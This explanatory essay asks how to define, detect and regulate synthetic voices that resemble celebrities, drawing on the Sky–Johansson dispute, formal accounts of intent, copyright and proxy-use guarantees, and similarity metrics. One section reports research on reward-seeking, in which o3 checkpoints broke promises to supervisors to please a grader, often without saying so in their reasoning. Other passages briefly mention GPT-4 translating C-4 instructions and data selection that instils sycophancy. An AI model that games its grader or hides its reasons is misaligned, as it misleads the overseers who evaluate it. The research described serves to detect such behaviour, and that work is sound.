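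The answer changes again if the panel could also have chosen a voice C, which was as warm as A and cost the same but lacked the resemblance. To a panel that values both warmth and the resemblance, C would be worth 8 points and A 9, and C would be worth as much as A if it were guaranteed to have the resemblance. The definition allows a comparison with any alternative the agent could have chosen, so this panel did intend the resemblance. A developer's record of the voices it rejected can therefore be better evidence of intent than its description of the voice it chose.

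### Chance, beliefs and means to an end

Ward and colleagues also account for the fact that an agent may intend an outcome in some circumstances and get it by luck in others. In their example, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine picks the minefield at random, the spy did not intentionally cause that. Similarly, if a panel hired an actress for her likeness to the target, but a fault in the text-to-speech model occasionally made every voice husky, the panel did not intentionally cause the likeness on those occasions, because any other actress would have sounded the same.

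The full definition is an inequality:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with the outcomes Y fixed as they would be under π in the settings W].

Here π is the policy the agent followed, π′ is an alternative, and E[U] is the *expected utility*, the average value of the results to the agent. The settings W are the chance circumstances in which the agent meant to cause the outcomes Y. If the inequality holds, and removing anything from Y or W would make it fail, the agent intended the outcomes Y in the settings W.

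A simpler check uses a graph whose arrows show what affects what. An agent can intend an outcome only if the arrows lead from the agent's decision to the outcome, and from the outcome to the agent's utility:

decision → outcome → utility.

In the causal diagram, an arrow runs from Bob's fire to Alice's car, but none runs from the car to anything Bob cares about. Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from that outcome to something the agent cares about. Such a path doesn't prove intent, because it means only that the agent would intend the outcome for some choice of numbers. The check can therefore show that a panel didn't intend the likeness, but not that it did.

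The path may have several steps, since an agent who intends an end also intends the means. A robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans. Suppose a panel wants only a popular product and has no interest in Johansson, but believes that users would prefer a voice like Samantha's. The path then runs from the choice of voice to the resemblance, and from the resemblance to popularity. If an equally warm voice without the resemblance would have been less popular, and the panel chose A for that reason, it intended the resemblance, and its purely commercial motive is no defence.

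The graph has to show the world as the agent believes it is. In an example from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to kill his uncle when nerves make him lose control of his car, and he runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him in this way. Similarly, a panel that never noticed a resemblance can't have intended it, even if the resemblance later made the voice popular.

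### Where the test breaks down

In the table, a voice could gain warmth and resemblance separately. That isn't possible if both depend on the same features. To guarantee that B resembles the target, an engineer would have to give it A's low pitch and breathiness, which would make it as warm as A. B would then be worth 8 points to a panel that cares only about warmth, and the test would wrongly indicate that the panel intended the resemblance.

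An analyst can treat warmth and resemblance as separate variables on paper and change one while holding the other fixed, but no possible voice corresponds to that change. The analyst would have to estimate how much the panel would value a voice that sounded just like the target but had no added warmth. That estimate would depend on how much the panel cared about the target, which is what the test was supposed to find out.

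The test therefore works best when the pool included warm voices that sounded nothing like the target. If the panel turned down one that was as warm and as cheap as the voice it chose, warmth can't explain the choice. If every warm voice in the pool resembled the target, the choice provides almost no evidence about intent.

An observer who doesn't know what the agent values can also use a version of the test, by fixing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment with a game-playing program that had learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another program, trained with coins in many places, did change course for the coin.

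Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting when the user's first message already mentioned a banana, but kept trying when the message mentioned an apple instead.

This behavioural version matches the original definition if the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it makes the best choice after any change to its circumstances, and if it also drops its original choice whenever an alternative is equally good. People on panels don't meet these conditions, because they get tired, stick with an early favourite and defend choices they have already made. A panel that kept choosing A after someone had guaranteed B's resemblance might have done so only because it didn't want to reopen the question.

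The intervention can also change what the agent considers. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm, although a mechanical reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make C-4. Similarly, if someone asked a panel whether it would take voice B after engineers had made it sound like Johansson, the members would start thinking about legal risk, so their refusal would reveal little about why they had chosen A.

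### Side-effects that someone foresaw

The definition covers *direct intent*, in which the agent wants the outcome for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Oblique intent*, which Ward and colleagues call indirect intent, also includes the almost certain side-effects of what the agent wanted. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance on the aircraft may not care whether the passengers die. Under the formal test, the bomber does not intend to kill them, but their deaths fall under oblique intent.

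A likeness can move from one category to another during a single casting. In the worked audition, choosing the best of 400 voices gave a 28% chance of a marked resemblance to the target. A panel that knew this figure would be taking a risk, but the resemblance would be far from certain. Once a member recognises the target in the winning tape, that member is no longer uncertain. Choosing that voice anyway for its warmth would make the likeness obliquely, but not directly, intended.

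Preference training can make a side-effect almost certain without anyone foreseeing it. With the weakest penalty in the earlier table, a small preference for resemblance put 98% of answers more than two standard deviations towards the target. A developer who had calculated this and continued would have obliquely intended the shift, but one who never thought of the target would not have intended it, directly or obliquely, however predictable it was.

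In the Sky case, the later decisions are harder to defend than the casting. The public record doesn't show that anyone choosing the voice in 2023 noticed a likeness. By May 2024, a reporter had raised the resemblance with one of OpenAI's vice presidents, and the company could expect at least some listeners to notice it again. If the people who chose Sky for the GPT-4o demonstration knew this, they obliquely intended that some listeners would think of Johansson, even if they picked the voice only because it worked well. OpenAI's word "deliberately" could mean direct intent alone or include oblique intent, and the law applies its own standards.

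### Whether a panel or a training run can intend anything

The test is easiest to apply to one person with stable preferences. If Murati alone chose the voices, as Jang said, it applies to her much as it does to Bob. It is harder to apply to a panel that votes.

Suppose a three-person panel votes unanimously for voice A over voice B, two members because A is warmer and one because it sounds like the target. If B were certain to sound like the target too, the third member would have no reason to prefer A, but the other two would still outvote her. The panel's choice wouldn't change, so the panel didn't intend the likeness, although one member did. If two members had wanted the likeness, both might switch to B, perhaps because it was cheaper, and change the result. Testing only the panel would therefore miss any member who sought an imitation but didn't decide the vote.

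Some panels don't have consistent preferences. For example, one member might rank three voices A, B, C, another might rank them B, C, A, and the third might rank them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent these majority preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The winner of pairwise votes depends on their order. The formal definition compares utilities, so it can't apply to this panel as a whole, but it can still apply to each member.

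In a simple case of preference optimisation, the behavioural test can give an exact result. In the earlier worked example, rewarding resemblance moved the average answer two standard deviations towards the target, and so did rewarding warmth alone.

Suppose the developer gives every answer the same resemblance score, regardless of its actual resemblance to the target. In the version that rewarded resemblance, all answers now earn the same reward. The formula multiplies every probability by the same number and then rescales them to add up to one, so the model doesn't change. In the version that rewarded warmth, the scores don't affect the reward, so the average answer still moves two standard deviations towards the target. The two original models resemble the target equally, but only the process that rewarded resemblance selected for it.

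For a training run, the behavioural test therefore amounts to Sober's question about causes. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a very broad range of systems could count as having intent under this test, since it requires only that a system adapts when its circumstances change. A training run does adapt, but it has no beliefs about the target and doesn't know that it is producing a likeness. It seems clearer to say that the run selected for the resemblance, and to keep "intended" for people and, possibly, trained models.

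### How to find out what a trained model pursues

A trained model is a better candidate for intent, because it can represent what people want and act on it. But a model trying to help its users behaves the same as one trying to get high scores from its *grader*, the automated process that evaluates its outputs, whenever the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these aims by changing what the model believes.

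Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. In one example, the first copy learns that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The second copy learns the reverse. Both then attempt the same task. If their behaviour differs, with each leaning towards what it learned the grader rewards, that is evidence of reward-seeking.

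Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but it risks the problem that arose with C-4. The invented preferences are often implausible, such as a rule from OpenAI's leadership about how to write loops in code, and a model might not believe them or might recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote the code that the users preferred. Fine-tuning on documents is meant to instil the belief before the model sees the prompt.

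Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish some coding. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

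The gap between the two rates is better evidence than either rate alone. In the early version, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of what the grader was said to reward. Comparing two copies trained on matching documents helps cancel out such effects.

The tests also covered harmless coding habits, such as whether to use double quotation marks, across 14 evaluations. The model's tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training, though the amount varied by evaluation. Its behaviour changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and didn't involve the grader. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more responsive to anything it read.

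As a further check, the researchers tested the method on the open model gpt-oss-120b and a copy that had learned to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86. The method thus identified a model that could be expected to be sensitive to its grader.

A model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide. On evaluations aimed at this behaviour, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%, so they must sometimes have done so without mentioning it.

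Some models may want approval for its own sake, while others may seek it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training that would change them. The method doesn't distinguish between the two. The difference doesn't matter for Ward and colleagues' definition, because an agent that seeks approval as a means still intends to get it.

A similar experiment could test whether a model is imitating a particular person. The experimenter would fine-tune one copy of the model on invented documents that describe a performer as slow-spoken and teasing, and another on documents that describe her as brisk and formal. If the model had merely picked up a teasing manner in earlier training, both copies should keep it. If it was imitating her, each copy should move towards the description it had read. Fine-tuning on descriptions of a teasing person might itself make a model tease, so the experimenter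 would also need two control copies, fine-tuned on the same descriptions of someone unrelated.

Højmark and colleagues didn't try this. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the team suggested the technique could reveal other dispositions, such as sycophancy or secret loyalties, but said they had not explored this much. A famous performer would be a harder case than an obscure one, because a few invented documents would have to outweigh everything the model had already read about her. The experiment can't be run on a casting panel, because nobody can give two copies of the same people different memories of *Her*.

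## How to write the prohibition so that it can be checked

OpenAI's rule about celebrities' voices forbids intentional imitation. To find a breach, an investigator has to establish intent, which is difficult when a panel made the choice and barely makes sense when a training run did. A developer or regulator could instead forbid access to the target, the use of the resemblance in making the choice, or the resemblance itself. Each version covers different likenesses and requires different evidence.

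### Forbidding the aim

A fuller version of OpenAI's rule might forbid anyone who writes a brief, scores candidates or chooses among them from seeking a resemblance to a protected person. This would prohibit only deliberate mimicry. It would allow a likeness that nobody sought, whether it arose independently of the target or depends heavily on it. Hiring an actress because her natural voice resembles the target's would break the rule, so OpenAI's statement, quoted by Fortune (2024), that Sky's actress was "using her own natural speaking voice" is not a complete defence. The drafter still has to decide whether the rule covers side-effects that someone foresaw, and whether a trained model's aims count.

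The evidence for a breach consists of messages, briefs, stated reasons and the candidates that the panel rejected. When a program does the choosing, auditors can also inspect its written objective. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, show why the objective matters, using a dispute about admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted men at a higher rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. Two universities could both take an applicant's choice of department into account, one to fill each department with the right number of students and the other as a covert way to change the balance of men and women. In both, gender affects admission through the choice of department, so that path alone can't show which university is discriminating.

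Everitt and colleagues ask whether the decision-maker would do better, by its own standards, if it could observe the sensitive fact. The first university would gain nothing from learning an applicant's gender, but the second might. For a casting, the test is whether a list of resemblance scores for the 400 tapes would have helped the panel get what it wanted. The list would help a panel that wants Samantha, but not one that wants warmth, which it can already hear on the tapes. The test can mislead if the panel can't hear the warmth directly. If the panel had only written notes on each actor, for example, resemblance to a famously warm voice would be a useful clue even if the panel had no interest in the celebrity.

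Everitt and colleagues accept that an outsider may be unable to find out a university's objective, but point out that developers know what objective they are training a system on. Knowing the objective helps less when it is to please raters, because the formula then contains only a predicted rating, and any preference for the target is hidden in the ratings.

### Forbidding access

An access rule might bar recordings of a protected person, and anything derived from them, from the training data. The idea comes from copyright. In the United States, someone who alleges copying must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. If two poets who have never read each other write the same poem, neither has copied the other. Computer scientists have formalized this idea mathematically, but for particular works, so their results apply to voices and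 manners only by analogy.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare the real model with a "safe" model that never had access to the protected work. The real model is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt x and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe(y | x).

Here p is the real model's probability, and the condition must hold for every protected work, each with its own safe model. An event, such as "the output is substantially similar to this novel", is a set of outputs. Adding up the inequality over that set gives

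p(event | x) ≤ 2^k · safe(event | x).

Any event is therefore at most 2^k times as probable under the real model as under a safe model, one that never saw the target. If k is 10 and the safe model would reproduce a page of the novel once in a billion attempts, the real model would do so at most about once in a million.

Vyas and colleagues also describe a way to build such a model. The developer splits the data in two, so that each protected work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For any protected work, at least one model was trained without it. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to one. If they add up to Z before rescaling, no output can become more than 1/Z times as probable as it was under either model, so k is log2(1/Z). With Z = 0.5, k is 1. In that case, if one model reproduces a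 work 30% of the time and the other would produce it once in a billion attempts, the combined model produces it at most twice in a billion.

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that this kind of guarantee is both too strict and too lenient. Copyright leaves ideas, facts and many parodies free to use, while the formula penalises any output that the safe models would rarely produce. A program that ignores its training data and always produces the same wholly original work can therefore fail the test.

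In their example of leniency, the photographer Lynn Goldsmith authorised a single illustration from her portrait of the singer Prince, but Andy Warhol made 16 works from it. A model trained on Warhol's pictures could reproduce what was original in Goldsmith's photograph even if the photograph was not in its training data. Deleting Johansson's recordings would similarly leave behind the impressions, parodies and imitators. A thorough developer would have to decide which friendly machine voices since 2013 derive from Samantha, with no obvious place to stop.

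Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a near access-free model can output exact copies. In one construction, the training program produces a model that outputs a work whenever a prompt states the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. After the split, only one of the two models contains the work. On that prompt, this model gives the work a probability of one and everything else zero, so the smaller of the two probabilities is zero for every output except the work. Rescaling then raises the work's probability from almost zero to one. The bound still holds, but Z is so small that k is enormous for this prompt. Nobody would train a model this way by accident, and Cohen thinks the method may still be useful in practice, but the definition doesn't guarantee what it was meant to.

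Repeated use is a more realistic problem, because a limit on each answer doesn't limit what a user can get from many answers. Cohen describes an attack in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi repeatedly prompted a protected image model and selected the result closest to a particular picture. This raised their success rate from 0.40% to 13.64%, although they had changed the protection method somewhat.

Cohen's alternative is based on *clean-room* engineering, in which a team builds a compatible product from a description of what the original does, without seeing the original. The definition compares the real model with one retrained without the protected work and everything derived from it. If a user's chance of copying would be at most β with the retrained model, it must be at most κ with the real one. Users who would have copied even with the retrained model are responsible for their own copying.

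Cohen shows that training with *differential privacy* can achieve this if the data contain at most one item stemming from each protected work. Under differential privacy, adding or removing any one item changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of about e^ε. If the data draw on N protected works, κ is then roughly e^ε · N · β. With ε = 1, 10,000 works and a user whose β is one in a million, the chance of copying is at most about 2.7%. With ε = 5, 200,000 works and the same β, the formula gives a number above one, which guarantees nothing. Cohen considers meeting the one-item condition hopeless for training a large model from scratch but feasible for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items.

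The condition on the data fails for a famous actress, since she may appear in thousands of recordings. Cohen also admits that nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. The practical proposal is that the provider should pay if the copied work appears too often in the training data, because experts can count how often it appears.

### Clean data and people who know the target

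A dependent likeness can arise even if the training data contains no trace of Johansson. Suppose a developer trains a voice model on such data and has a panel pick the best of 400 generated voices. Choosing from 400 candidates makes any outcome at most 400 times as probable, so the procedure is near access-free with k = log2 400, or about 8.6. But in the worked audition, choosing from 400 raised the chance of a marked resemblance from 2.3% to 28%. If the panel's taste came from *Her*, that extra resemblance came from Johansson, through the panel's memory of the film.

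The bound can't rule this out, because it was designed for long works that nobody would reproduce by chance. Voices resemble each other by chance much more often. When 2.3% of candidates already have the likeness, the bound exceeds 100% once k reaches about 5.5.

Selection can also put a trait into training data that didn't seem to contain it. The *logit-linear selection* method in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* starts with an ordinary collection of preferred and rejected answers. A model scores each pair with and without an instruction describing a trait, and the method keeps the pairs where the instruction most increases the model's leaning towards the preferred answer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied this to an existing preference dataset, with sycophancy and misalignment as the traits. Training on the selected pairs increased the trait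 in several student models more than training on a random subset did. Lecture notes from MIT explain such effects as weak correlations that add up and amplify tendencies the model already had.

In these experiments, the instruction stands in for a panel member who has *Her* in mind. The researchers chose the trait on purpose, so the experiments show that selection can carry a hidden influence, but they don't show that a panel's unexamined taste would be strong enough to have that effect. They also used general traits rather than one person's manner.

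An access rule therefore has to cover the people who write the brief, choose and score, as well as the data. Clean-room engineers already accept this, since prior familiarity with the product disqualifies a team. For an obscure target, a developer could recruit choosers who have never heard the person. That would be difficult for Johansson, and even choosers who had never heard her might have grown up with products whose makers admired the film. Developers whose products resemble nobody would also break a rule this strict if someone on the panel had seen the film.

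### Forbidding the route

A third rule would let the developer know about the target but forbid using that knowledge. It might bar any quantity that tracks resemblance to a protected person from affecting which candidate survives, unless a reviewer has approved it.

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives a definition for a similar problem. A store may promise not to use pregnancy in its advertising, but purchases of prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion reveal much the same information. A program makes *proxy use* of a protected fact if some quantity it computes along the way both tracks that fact and influences the output. The researchers want programs to "simulate ignorance" of the protected fact, even if they could infer it.

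They measure both conditions on a scale from 0 to 1. For tracking, they use

1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z),

where X is the quantity, Z is the protected fact and H is uncertainty in bits. The measure is 1 if each perfectly predicts the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Prediction must work in both directions because a full recording, for example, reveals whether a voice resembles Johansson's, but the resemblance doesn't reveal the recording. If one direction were enough, any program that listened to voices would break the rule. Influence is the chance that the output changes when an auditor replaces the quantity with its value for another, randomly chosen candidate.

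An auditor who sees only the results can miss proxy use. The store could hide the link between pregnancy and advertising by also sending baby adverts to customers who aren't pregnant and never look at adverts. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) argues more generally that proxy use can occur without an association between the protected trait and the outcomes, and that an association between the trait and the inputs isn't enough to prove it. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable conditions at once, so their own definition requires the auditor to look at the code.

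Removing an obvious proxy may just produce a new one. Datta and colleagues trained a program to predict income from census data on about 48,000 adults, leaving out marital status. The program relied on relationship status, which is nearly the same thing. When they removed that and retrained the program, it combined age, sex and capital losses into another stand-in for marriage. Similarly, a voice-scoring program that could no longer use huskiness might use pitch and pace. The researchers' repair method instead replaces the offending part of the finished program and leaves most of the rest unchanged.

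Someone also has to judge which proxies are acceptable. A program that predicted students' grades used short study time, which tracked alcohol consumption but is also plainly relevant to grades. Warmth poses the same problem in a casting, because it may track resemblance to the target and still be a legitimate criterion. The definition doesn't depend on why a quantity tracks the target, so it can apply to an independent likeness as readily as to a dependent one.

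The test can also miss a detector when the likeness is rare. In an invented example, 10 of 400 voices resemble the target, and a program shortlists a voice only if a hidden detector fires. The detector fires for eight of those ten and for eight others. It scores about 0.26 for tracking but only 0.08 for influence, because replacing its output for one voice with its output for another random voice usually leaves the shortlisting decision unchanged. An auditor who set both thresholds at 0.1 would clear a program that chose its shortlist with a crude detector of Johansson's likeness. A rule about likeness would work better if influence were measured among the voices that resemble the target.

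Datta and colleagues tested decision trees and other fairly simple programs, and said that deep learning would need new techniques. Later work on language models suggests what those techniques might look like. For example, OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that both tracked a persona and influenced the output. That persona was a general character, though, and one performer's manner would probably be harder to isolate.

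A developer could also train the system so that it gains nothing by taking the forbidden route. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give the example of a robot rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points but a person is blocking it, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary reward-maximising robot pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Under a *path-specific objective*, the designers calculate the reward after a push as if the person were still blocking the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path.

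For a voice, the developer would score every candidate as if its resemblance to the target were the same. This removes selection for resemblance, but there can still be selection of resemblance through traits correlated with it. Suppose the reward in the earlier example of preference training counts warmth at 0.4 per unit and resemblance at 0.2, with the same correlation and penalty as before. Resemblance then rises by four standard deviations. If the developer holds the resemblance term constant, resemblance still rises by two standard deviations because it is correlated with warmth.

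Farquhar and colleagues found a similar remainder in a simulated recommendation system. Removing the incentive to change users' tastes slowed the drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. They also note that experiments often can't identify the effects a designer wants to exclude when these unfold over several steps, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. In preference training, the difficulty begins earlier, because a rater gives one verdict on the whole answer and can't say how much of that verdict was due to the target.

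### Forbidding the outcome

The last rule forbids releasing any voice whose similarity to a protected person's exceeds a set threshold, whatever caused the likeness. The "no-go voice list" that OpenAI recommended was a rule of this kind. Such a rule covers independent, dependent and deliberate likenesses, and the only evidence needed is a similarity score, if the developer has a reliable way to calculate one. It would allow a failed attempt at mimicry.

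An outcome rule harms people who naturally sound like someone famous. After OpenAI withdrew Sky, the actress who voiced it wrote in a statement published by The Washington Post that the backlash at times "feels personal". Jang, who had listened to her for countless hours, thought she sounded nothing like Johansson, though both voices were breathy and husky. Under such a rule, an actress in this position could lose work for a resemblance that she didn't choose and that people who know her don't hear, and the more famous person would in effect control the use of other people's similar voices.

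The number of actors affected depends on the length of the list. If only one voice in 1,000 crosses the threshold for any given celebrity, and the list has 500 celebrities, an actor has about a 39% chance of matching at least one of them. At one in 10,000, the chance is about 5%. The true figures would be lower if the celebrities sounded like one another, but higher for the actors a casting panel prefers if the panel favors the same vocal qualities that make celebrities popular.

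An exception for natural voices would protect these actors, but it would also let a company search for a natural soundalike. To prevent this, the exception would have to exclude anyone hired for the resemblance, and the investigator would again have to look for an aim. A high score could instead lead to an inquiry. Elkin-Koren and colleagues suggest something similar for near access-freeness, where exceeding the threshold would raise a flag but not necessarily be prohibited.

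### The difficulty of screening

A checker can't measure resemblance to a person without some representation of that person, such as recordings or an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar voices close together. People who want nothing to do with synthetic voices would have to supply samples of their own, and anyone whose voice wasn't on file would have no protection. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for preventing the reproduction of copyrighted text, has the same limitation, because it assumes someone already knows which works to protect.

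Datta and colleagues faced this problem with pregnancy, which few stores record. To find out whether a program uses it, an auditor may first have to infer which customers are pregnant. Datta and colleagues consider that inference justified because the auditor's purpose is different, and they suggest giving the task to an internal auditor or a trusted third party. Separating the audit from development is even more important for voices, because a developer that holds recordings of the target for screening has access that another rule might forbid.

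The checker's answers can also leak information about the target voice. A developer that received exact similarity scores could use them to breed voices towards the target, as witnesses do with faces in EvoFIT. A pass or fail result reveals at most one bit per voice, but that adds up over thousands of submissions. Even an honest developer that adjusted a voice until it passed might end up with one that sounded just as similar to listeners as before.

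After a high screening score, a developer also can no longer truthfully say that it had no idea its voice resembled anyone. If it releases the voice anyway, the resemblance is at least a side effect that it foresaw. A rule that forbids only aiming for a resemblance therefore gives developers a reason not to screen. Making the check compulsory and keeping the result removes that reason, and lets a developer use a low score as evidence of good faith.

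| What the rule forbids | Independent likeness | Dependent likeness | Deliberate mimicry | Evidence of a breach | How the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aim | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Messages, briefs, rejected candidates, written objectives | People can hide their aims or avoid learning about a likeness |
| Access | Allowed if nobody involved had access | Forbidden if the rule covers people as well as data | Forbidden if the rule covers people as well as data | Data records, choosers' exposure to the target | Famous people are in almost everyone's data and memory |
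| The route | Allowed unless a feature that tracks the target affected the choice | Forbidden if such a feature affected the choice | Forbidden if it affected the choice | Code, internal quantities, experiments on the process | Legitimate qualities such as warmth may track the target, and by-products remain |
| The outcome | Forbidden above the threshold | Forbidden above the threshold | Forbidden above the threshold | Similarity score | Natural soundalikes lose work, and people not on the list have no protection |

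## How to measure whether an output resembles a person

Enforcing a ban on releasing voices that sound too much like a protected person requires a way to score similarity. Software can score voices, faces and painting styles within seconds, but its scores only partly agree with human judgments, and even a perfectly accurate score wouldn't show why two voices are alike.

### How software compares two voices

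Most systems turn each recording, whatever its length, into an embedding, which is a list of perhaps 192 or 256 numbers. Engineers collect recordings of thousands of people, label each with the speaker's name and train a neural network to tell the speakers apart. Training adjusts the network until it produces similar embeddings for recordings of the same person and different embeddings for recordings of different people. The network can also produce embeddings for people who weren't in the training recordings.

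The numbers in a speaker embedding rarely correspond to a single trait such as pitch. *CoLMbo-SV* (2026), which proposes a more explainable way to compare speakers, notes that an embedding mixes pitch, voice quality, timing and the recording channel. Two recordings of the same person may therefore score as less similar if one was made in a studio and the other over a telephone.

To compare two embeddings a and b, the software usually calculates their *cosine similarity*:

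cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. The bottom treats each list as an arrow in space and multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. Dividing by these lengths means that only the arrows' directions affect the score. With two numbers per voice, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, so the arrows point in nearly the same direction. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and score 0, while (3, 4) and (−3, −4) point in opposite directions and score −1.

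An engineer sets a threshold on the similarity score to decide whether two recordings come from the same person. If the threshold is too low, the system accepts too many strangers, and if it is too high, the system rejects too many genuine matches. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes are equally common. Good systems get below 2% on standard tests.

### Where listeners disagree with the software

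Those tests check the software against the speaker's name rather than against what people hear. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same person, and collected almost 125,000 answers. The voices were those of 100 American public figures, and some pairs included a clone that a commercial text-to-speech system had made from a real recording. Pairs of different speakers always matched in gender, age bracket and broad accent group.

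| Pair of recordings | Answers of "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two parts of one recording | 91% |
| Two recordings of one speaker | 69% |
| A speaker and a clone of that speaker's voice | 59% |
| Two different speakers | 26% |
| A speaker and a clone of a different speaker's voice | 27% |

Listeners thought a cloned voice was someone else in 41% of answers, even though a clone is a clear case of copying. They also mistook two unrelated people for the same person in about a quarter of answers. A listening test can therefore miss a real copy or wrongly identify an unrelated voice as one.

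Tang and Groh then compared the listeners' answers with scores from 11 speech models. Listeners disagreed, so no model could predict their answers perfectly. The best model explained 61% of the predictable variation. Its answers matched the majority's on 79% of pairs, while the average listener agreed with the majority of the others on 73%. This model had an equal error rate of 12%, but it predicted listeners' answers as well as models with rates below 2% did.

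In a dispute like the one over Sky, both sides may accept that the voices belong to different people and disagree only about how similar they are. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested software on this harder question, using 16,905 pairs of different speakers whose similarity listeners had rated from 1 to 6. Across 35 combinations of network and training method, the correlation between a network's equal error rate and its agreement with listeners was practically zero (+0.07).

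The training method mattered much more. In one network, changing it raised the correlation with listeners' ratings from 0.11 to 0.41 while the equal error rate stayed at 1.47%. The methods with the lowest correlations spread speakers across many independent directions, which helps to separate individuals but can place two soundalikes almost as far apart as two people who sound nothing alike. When Chen and colleagues limited a network to three numbers per voice, its correlation with the ratings reached 0.74, but networks restricted in this way identified speakers poorly, with equal error rates of at least 13%. A bank's voice-security system may therefore be a bad choice for judging soundalikes.

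Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, compared 43 larger speech and audio models with human ratings of voice similarity, on a scale from −3 (very dissimilar) to +3 (very similar). The models agreed only partly with the human ratings, and how closely they agreed depended heavily on their design.

The choice of listeners also matters. Earlier studies that Tang and Groh cite found that people are less likely to mistake one speaker for two if they know the speaker's voice. In 78% of *VIPBench* trials, the listener didn't correctly name the first speaker. Johansson's friends and a random group of ChatGPT users could therefore judge Sky differently, so a rule that relies on listeners should specify which group counts. The organisers would also need to mix in recordings of other actresses and withhold the target's name from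 listeners, because anyone who has read about the dispute knows which answer to expect.

### Faces and artistic styles

Face recognition works in much the same way. A widely used network called ArcFace turns each photograph into an embedding, and software compares two photographs by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. ArcFace was trained to recognise individuals, so it has the same weakness as the voice networks in judging whether two different people look alike.

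*PerFace* (2025) retrains ArcFace on human judgments to correct this. Annotators choose which of two faces looks more like a reference face. Training adjusts the embeddings unless the rejected face is already farther from the reference than the chosen one by a sufficient margin. The resulting distances should follow perceived similarity more closely.

Networks that predict human judgments equally well on ordinary faces can still disagree about a disputed pair. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) compared six networks with the judgments of 864 people, who arranged pairs of faces by how different they looked. All six predicted these judgments about equally well on randomly generated faces seen from the front. The researchers then generated pairs on which the networks disagreed as much as possible,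 and on these some networks were clearly more accurate than others. None fully explained the human judgments. If each side in a lawsuit brings its own face-matching software, both programs may have passed the same test on random faces and still disagree about whether the output resembles the plaintiff.

For artistic style, the usual measure has been the Contrastive Style Descriptor, which Somepalli and colleagues published in 2024. They trained an image network on paintings labelled by artist, so that works by the same artist would have similar embeddings, each made up of 768 numbers. They tested it mainly on finding stylistically related pictures in a collection. Other researchers later began using its cosine score as an absolute measure of how faithfully a picture imitates an artist.

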